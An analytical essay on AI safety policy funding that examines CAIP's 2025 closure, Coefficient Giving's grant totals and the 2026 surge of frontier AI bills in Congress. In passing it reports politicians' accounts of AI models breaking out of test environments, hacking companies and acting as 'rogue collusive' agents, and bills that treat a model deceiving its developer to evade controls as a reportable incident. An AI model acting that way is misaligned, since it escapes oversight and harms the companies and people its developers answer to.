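Some people familiar with CAIP's fundraising thought its own mistakes contributed most to the closure, especially hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that did not suit them. Green-Lowe's account gives this some support, since most of the founding team left and he had to do at least three jobs at once. If this is the main explanation, the closure is no evidence about anyone's reason for doing policy work, because even a donor who was certain that AGI was two years away would prefer a well-run lobbying group to a badly run one.

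However, much of the turmoil came before or during 2024, when donors were still generous, so bad management can explain the sudden fall in funding only if donors learned about it late. They may have, since Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP's reputation seemed to have "quietly plummeted", and some funders mentioned what third parties had told them. If several of the eight funders relied on the same reports, their refusals were not eight independent judgements.

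Another possible explanation is that funders set a very high standard for advocacy. A poor research paper mostly wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. This explains the timing only if the standard rose between 2024 and 2025. The fight over SB 1047 and the change of president could plausibly have led donors to raise it. Those donors would have been responding to politics, though not necessarily because they had lost hope of success. A donor who fears a backlash might refuse to fund a risky campaign even while officials are listening.

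Green-Lowe also blamed funders' preference for research over advocacy. A constant preference would explain why CAIP had few potential donors, but not why it raised a salary in an hour one year and nothing from eight funders the next. Something must have made research more attractive to funders or advocacy less so.

Readers of the appeal suggested two other causes. One, who worked in government relations, thought press coverage linking advocates to their funders had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors. Another suspected that many large funders had investments in AI companies, or were close to people who did, but was not confident that this had affected CAIP. The same reader noted that Jaan Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic.

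The clearest evidence of an opportunity-driven exit is that some funders told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed effective. But he did not say how many gave this reason or which ones, and donors can also use it to politely refuse a group whose work they do not rate highly.

These funders' other spending is a better guide to their views on policy work. MIRI was running its own policy campaign. Longview supported US policy advocacy in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Open Philanthropy put more than $140 million into AI governance that year. So at least three of the eight still funded policy work in the year they turned CAIP down. These three had not given up on policy, although they may have given up on CAIP or on the kind of open lobbying it did.

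### What Open Philanthropy said about politics

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, calls Coefficient Giving the biggest funder in the field by far. The funder's decisions therefore affect many groups, and it has explained them at length every year.

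In the spring of 2024, Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough good projects. Its chief executive gave both of the usual reasons in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). He saw new legislation, high-level summits and the AI safety institutes as signs that progress on AI risk had become more achievable, and rapid advances had led him to expect more transformative effects from AI. He also wrote that good projects had gone unfunded since late 2022, when the Future Fund, a large donor financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed.

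The political reason had weakened by the next review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), published about six weeks after Trump took office. Open Philanthropy had seen less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023, and Berger called progress on policy "disappointing". He had not predicted how strongly opponents of regulation would organise, and wondered whether safety advocates had made avoidable mistakes. But he called technical safety research "increasingly fruitful", and Open Philanthropy invited proposals for at least $40 million of it.

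Open Philanthropy's shift from politics to research was not only a response to governments losing interest. Berger also said that it should have expanded its technical funding earlier, which would have been while governments were still fairly receptive. It had been slow because it struggled to hire senior staff, had been disappointed by its past technical grants, and had not noticed quickly enough that better AI models were making safety research more productive. Research had become a better option, which is a reason to spend more on it whatever happens in Washington.

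Open Philanthropy continued to support binding rules. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had a crucial role and could use many policy tools immediately. They wanted AI safety to remain a bipartisan cause and regulation to be proportionate to the risk, and they were usually sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst dangers. The proposals they found valuable included California's SB 53 and a federal bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

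CAIP had publicly endorsed that federal bill. Its own model law covered only the most advanced systems and chips, and CAIP had adapted the text for Republicans after first publishing it under a Democratic president. Open Philanthropy's stated principles don't rule out funding a group like this. The refusal probably had more to do with CAIP's methods or competence than with its aims.

The bipartisan rule is harder to follow when one party controls Washington, because the source of a group's money affects who will listen to it. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explains that right-of-centre groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that some conservative groups that could do useful AI policy work may not suit Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Many grantees also want no single donor to provide most of their budget, so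 money from other donors can allow them to accept more from Good Ventures. After the 2024 election, Good Ventures may have been poorly suited to support some of the groups most able to reach the government. A change of president can therefore reduce what a funder can do in policy, even if it wants to do more.

The same essay, published in October 2025, reported that advances in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and communications. This was more hopeful than Berger's view in March, although the White House had not become friendlier since. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract other donors at the time, which gave it a reason to be optimistic.

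Two weeks later Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that some people had wrongly taken Open Philanthropy to be against AI, or against technology in general. It was not leaving any area of grantmaking, and governance remained a priority. The change resembled the reframing by advocacy groups that year, except that Open Philanthropy announced that only the label had changed.

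### Where its money went

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The only annual total for governance is in a 2026 job advertisement, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, which says the governance and policy team moved more than $140 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's reviews of 2023 and 2024 include no comparable figure, though Berger wrote that grants for catastrophic risks as a whole had not increased much in 2023. The organisation expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January that year.

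Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from later in 2026, has larger totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding".

| Coefficient Giving's funding | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| AI governance and policy | – | more than $140 million | expected to grow |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for more than $1 billion |
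| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | more than $150 million so far |

The totals of $168 million and $351 million may or may not include governance. If they do, subtracting the technical grants leaves at most $122 million for governance in 2024, and governance funding would have grown by at least 15 percent in the year of the reversal. If they do not, governance funding could have risen or fallen. The sums are only roughly comparable, because some may include money from other donors.

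Technical funding grew to 3.4 times its earlier level. Governance funding grew as fast only if it started from about $41 million or less in 2024. Otherwise it fell relative to technical funding, as we would expect if the funder cared about political opportunity or had found better research to fund. But governance still received nearly as much as technical safety in 2025, and a funder that was giving up on policy would probably not have spent that much on it.

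Much of this money could have gone to work very unlike CAIP's. The governance team funds research, training, technical standards and company policy as well as advocacy. Its request for proposals listed six subjects, including legal research and threat analysis but not lobbying. Open Philanthropy did give $3 million over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, whose work includes promoting AI issues to a wider audience, so it was not against all advocacy. Open Philanthropy's public grants database cannot show how much went to each kind of work. Berger warned in March 2025 that the database was increasingly inaccurate because it generally left out grants from other donors.

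The rising totals are also poor evidence of what Coefficient Giving believed about AI timelines. Its biosecurity funding more than doubled in 2025, and its total giving rose by more than half. Good Ventures wanted to give money away faster, and other donors had more than doubled their contributions. A funder whose budget is growing like this can increase its policy grants without deciding that policy has become more important.

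### Preparing for short timelines

Timelines influenced how Coefficient Giving worked. In his March 2026 letter, Berger admitted that he had begun each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and he was struck by how much more accurate people with short timelines had been. In early 2025 the organisation set a goal of responding faster if transformative AI turned out to be close. Claire Zabel, one of its senior staff, now leads a team for this purpose. As well as making grants, the team can do research, recruit founders for new organisations and work with companies.

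The goal dates from roughly the months when Washington lost interest in AI safety. The team's task covers anything money can improve, so the new urgency did not necessarily go mainly into policy, as someone who sees a short timeline as a reason to stay in policy might expect. Elsewhere in the organisation, the clearest effect was faster grantmaking. Coefficient Giving simplified grant approval for its technical request for proposals. In 2026, it took 12 days from the first conversation to agree to give $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

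*We're Urgently Scaling* gives shorter timelines as the first reason for the 2026 expansion. The second is that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations, perhaps partly from people who got rich from AI, and organisations need time to hire before they can use the money well. Coefficient Giving also considers most of its work worthwhile even if transformative AI is far off, so the expansion would not necessarily stop if timelines lengthened.

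Coefficient Giving began looking for people with campaigning experience before Congress's interest returned. With a deadline of 19 January 2026, it advertised for a *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* to fund polling, coalition-building, media campaigns and the training of spokespeople on AI governance. It expected many strong candidates to come from advocacy or campaigns. Later in 2026 it advertised for a political strategist who had run or funded issue campaigns, and it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

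The January advertisement is modest evidence that Coefficient Giving was not just following officials' lead, since the White House was still trying to override state AI laws. It is consistent with a belief that the public had become easier to reach, and also with a belief that time was short and the field needed better campaigners soon. Green-Lowe had complained in his appeal that funders spent too little on advocacy. Eight months later Coefficient Giving, the largest of those funders, was hiring to expand it.

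Technical work still attracted the largest grants. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about as much as its governance team is known to have directed in all of 2025. There is no separate governance total for 2026 yet, so it is unclear whether policy's share rose or fell as giving moved towards a billion dollars a year.

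### Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money

Advocates who could not get money from Open Philanthropy had few other funders to ask. The most important was Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that SFF gave about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025, less than a tenth of its estimate for Coefficient Giving. SFF planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, so it did not expand in the same way. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and off-switches, most of which a government would have to impose.

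SFF has supported several groups that lobby, including CAIP, Encode and the CAIS Action Fund. But in 2025, according to Green-Lowe, it announced that it would put limits on grants to organisations with CAIP's tax status, 501(c)(4). Such groups may lobby freely and endorse candidates, but donations to them are not tax-deductible. Green-Lowe did not give SFF's reason, which may have had more to do with the rules on charitable giving than with politics.

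Even a generous SFF grant would probably have come too late, because Green-Lowe expected the fund to pay out in September or October and CAIP's money would last only until the end of May. A group with six months of reserves might have survived the same year with the same donors. For a small organisation, the timing of funders' decisions can matter as much as their beliefs about AI.

MIRI already had reserves when it received large donations in early 2026. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), published in June, reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's December fundraiser had fallen well short of its target, so the group had expected to spend much of 2026 fundraising. Instead, it roughly tripled its reserves and could hire with more confidence. If MIRI's policy work grows after this, part of the reason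 will be that its donors were able and willing to fund it.

Moskovitz's reasons are not public. MIRI presented the gift as his own, not as a grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's leaders favour proportionate regulation, while MIRI wants a worldwide halt. He made the gift months before members of Congress began pressing for votes on AI bills in September, so he was probably not reacting to a political opening in Washington. Shorter timelines, the reception of MIRI's book or a larger budget for giving could each explain the gift.

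The same $10 million would have covered CAIP's costs for about six years. CAIP had asked for much less than MIRI, from its donors and from Congress, and its proposals were closer to what congressional staff were willing to discuss. If donors had been choosing only the policies most likely to pass, CAIP should have been easier to fund than MIRI.

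## Who increased policy work when interest returned in 2026

Washington became interested in AI safety again in 2026, about a year after CAIP closed, which gives us a second chance to see why organisations did policy work. Organisations that depended on political opportunity should have returned or expanded, while those acting on short timelines should have expanded only as far as shorter forecasts or new donations explain. OpenAI's public position fits the political opportunity pattern fairly well, although the company attributes the change to better AI models. Most safety groups are harder to judge because they had never left.

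### How interest returned

The change began in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. The Commerce Department then used export-control powers to restrict access to two later Anthropic models, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

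Congress was still considering overriding state AI laws in early June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The office of Rep. Whitesides described a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the statement.

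Much of the pressure on Congress came within eight days in September. On the 9th OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The next day, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On the 13th Senator Adam Schiff wrote that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that AI was advancing far faster than people had assumed (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). By the 15th Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, and on the 16th a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders.

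By 9 October the White House had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had also backed a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

Most of these politicians gave AI incidents and new capabilities as their reasons. Representative Sara Jacobs, for example, said companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The same events could convince an advocacy group that officials were ready to act and that little time was left.

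### The three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
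| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside AI companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still in committee. Under the bill, a new under secretary would license independent evaluators and receive reports of serious incidents. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls among these incidents. The November revision added the risk from AI that improves itself, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

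The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, that power may be the most valuable part of the bill. The sponsors were still asking for comments when Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

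None of the three would override stronger state laws. Six months after the June draft, this was a large change in what members of Congress were willing to propose.

### OpenAI in 2023, 2025 and 2026

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take that licence away. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he also wanted models to pass safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape, and wanted independent experts to audit the results. He said licensing was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for the models of 2023.

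When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked him and three other industry witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The witnesses from the chipmaker AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft all said yes, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. Altman accepted that there should be some guardrails and agreed with another senator that rules should depend on the level of risk. But he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

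In September 2026, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it," he wrote in OpenAI's statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four more California bills, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He cited the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up research, and a call for "extreme caution" from the company's chief scientist.

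Lehane used "policy window" in a slightly different sense from Kingdon. Lehane's window closes when AI capabilities outpace the institutions meant to govern them, so on his account OpenAI acted because time was short. However, he also noted that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress, which is a reason based on political opportunity.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI asks for whatever suits the politics of the day. Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guessed after the 2025 hearing that Altman was doing his best to represent his business and "fit in with the vibes". OpenAI's record supports this reading. AI models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, yet Altman asked for less regulation, so growing capabilities cannot explain both changes of position. Political opinion in Washington can explain both, because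 it turned against regulation before the 2025 hearing and back towards it before the 2026 statement.

OpenAI could reply that Altman always meant licensing for a later stage of AI, which has now arrived. That reasonably explains 2026, but not why vetting became "disastrous" in 2025, when that stage was closer than in 2023. Part of the answer may be that the proposals differed, since licensing a few very large projects burdens the industry less than vetting every system. The political mood doesn't fully explain the change either, because the other three witnesses faced the same senators as Altman and still wanted federal standards. OpenAI's commercial interests or Altman's own views probably mattered too.

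The timing of OpenAI's return doesn't settle whether the company was responding to renewed political interest. Its blueprint for federal rules was already public in June, before the rush in September, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But administration officials had already changed their tone by June. The institute also noted that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models would limit how strict the blueprint could be, and that the blueprint covered liability for severe harms with only a single principle.

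OpenAI has returned to only part of what Altman proposed in 2023. Lehane asked for testing, independent assessment and incident reports, but not for licences. The MONITOR Act is much closer to Altman's proposal, since it would require approval before release. OpenAI's response to it should be more informative than the September endorsements, which covered bills that California's legislature had already passed.

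More policy work by an AI company may not mean more support for safety. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This lobbying would still count as an increase in policy work if measured by the number of meetings.

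### Safety groups in 2026

CAIP had prepared for renewed interest in AI policy, but it no longer existed when that interest came. Its model law, like the SAFE AI Act, included developer liability and a power to block releases. None of the other groups that worked on federal policy in 2025 had clearly stopped, so any increase in their work in 2026 would be an expansion rather than a return.

The September letter to Senate leaders shows which organizations were working on federal policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, FLI and others asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and the preservation of states' right to go further. The letter cited several whistleblowers and a summer of incidents involving groups of AI agents.

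These demands were not new for ARI, which had argued for binding standards in 2025. They were a larger change for the CAIS Action Fund, which in March 2025 had demanded only stronger reporting from American developers. The new political opportunity could explain the change, but the incidents could also have persuaded its leaders that stronger rules were necessary, and signing a joint letter takes little effort.

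Signatures can also depend on money. In November Dan Hendrycks of CAIS signed a statement criticising Anthropic. He said that many safety groups had privately agreed with it but felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding. If he is right, joint letters don't reliably show what groups believe.

MIRI changed course the least. In the autumn it launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and released a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance. It also gave away 1,000 electronic copies of its book. MIRI was more active than before, but in late 2025 it had already planned to respond faster to news and enlarge its communications team, and Moskovitz's $10 million made that easier. It still demanded a worldwide halt. ControlAI also kept its focus on extinction, and both it and ARI backed the kill switch bill.

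Some of the growth in public campaigning began before the Mythos announcement, so it cannot have been a response to the administration's later change of mood. It could have been a response to public discontent with AI, which was already strong. In February, Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The protest's organiser had been through the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make videos about AI safety.

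These signs show that groups were active, but not how large their work was. Most groups will not publish their 2026 accounts until 2027, so it is too early to say which moved money or staff into federal work. Their largest funder was expanding quickly that year, and some groups would probably have grown even if Congress had stayed uninterested.

### Advocates who gave up on legislation

In November, as momentum was building in Congress, some people in AI safety lost hope in policy because of short timelines. They feared that AI would soon be able to train its own successors without human help. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that some people in the San Francisco area had "basically given up on legislation or bilateral treaties" because they thought neither could happen fast enough. That left them trying to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily, which Piper considered a terrible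 plan.

In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) agreed with Piper that giving up was premature. They thought Congress could move quickly when it wanted to, but that the states were more likely to act fast. The day before, California's governor-elect had promised to start work in January on proposals that would let the state limit self-improving AI and order emergency shutdowns.

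In the same weeks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development continued as it was. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of no superintelligence within 18 months would be about 54 percent. So if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, its main rules would be slightly more likely than not to start in time. Each month of delay would lower that chance, but on Christiano's estimate it was too early to give up on federal law.

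Piper and Hashim did not name the people who had given up, so we cannot tell whether any organisation closed a policy programme. But their accounts are direct evidence against the simple view that short timelines keep people in policy work.

### How Leicht's forecast has fared

In early 2026, Leicht forecast deadlock until the November midterms, followed by a brief opening. The forecast has so far been right about legislation, since Congress passed no law on frontier AI before the election.

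Events also give some support to his view that Democrats had reason to wait. Hashim and Irwin write that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill through after the election, before the new Congress met. Democrats won the election and will take control in January.

Leicht was less accurate about what Congress would discuss. He expected that "not much else will happen in policy until the midterms", and advised safety advocates to attach their ideas to popular issues such as child safety and jobs. He also thought a deal might include broader limits on state laws. But all three December proposals deal directly with the dangers of frontier AI and let states go further. A bill that can pass may look different from these, so his advice could still prove sound. It is too early to tell whether the opening he expected in 2027 will appear.

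His forecast also complicates the test. If an organisation believed the forecast, it had a good reason to hire lobbyists in early 2026, before officials became interested, so that they would be ready in January 2027. Early hiring could therefore be a sign of either short timelines or political opportunity. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Obernolte, quotes a Democratic supporter of the bill, Scott Peters, who thought in July that the window was already closing. People who disagreed about when the window would be open would have expanded their policy work at different times, even if political opportunity was their only reason.

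### Why 2026 is a weaker test than 2025

In 2026 AI progress and political interest rose together, partly because the same models and incidents caused both. An organisation that expanded its policy work could have been responding to either.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks a group is equally likely to be driven by timelines or by opportunity. If timelines had stayed the same, an opportunity-driven group might have had a 0.8 chance of expanding and a timeline-driven group a 0.3 chance. Expansion would then make it 73 percent likely that the group was driven by opportunity. But shorter timelines and larger donations might have raised the timeline-driven group's chance of expanding to 0.7, which would reduce that likelihood to 53 percent.

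May to October is probably the most useful period for telling whether groups were responding to shorter timelines or to something else. Officials' interest rose sharply in those months, while the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts only slightly in August and didn't make its large revision until November. A group that shared those forecasts and hired new lobbyists in the summer was more likely responding to politics or new money than to a shorter timeline. OpenAI's September statement is harder to interpret because the company knew what its own models could do before outsiders did. Federal lobbying reports, which registered organisations file every quarter, could show which safety groups expanded during those months.
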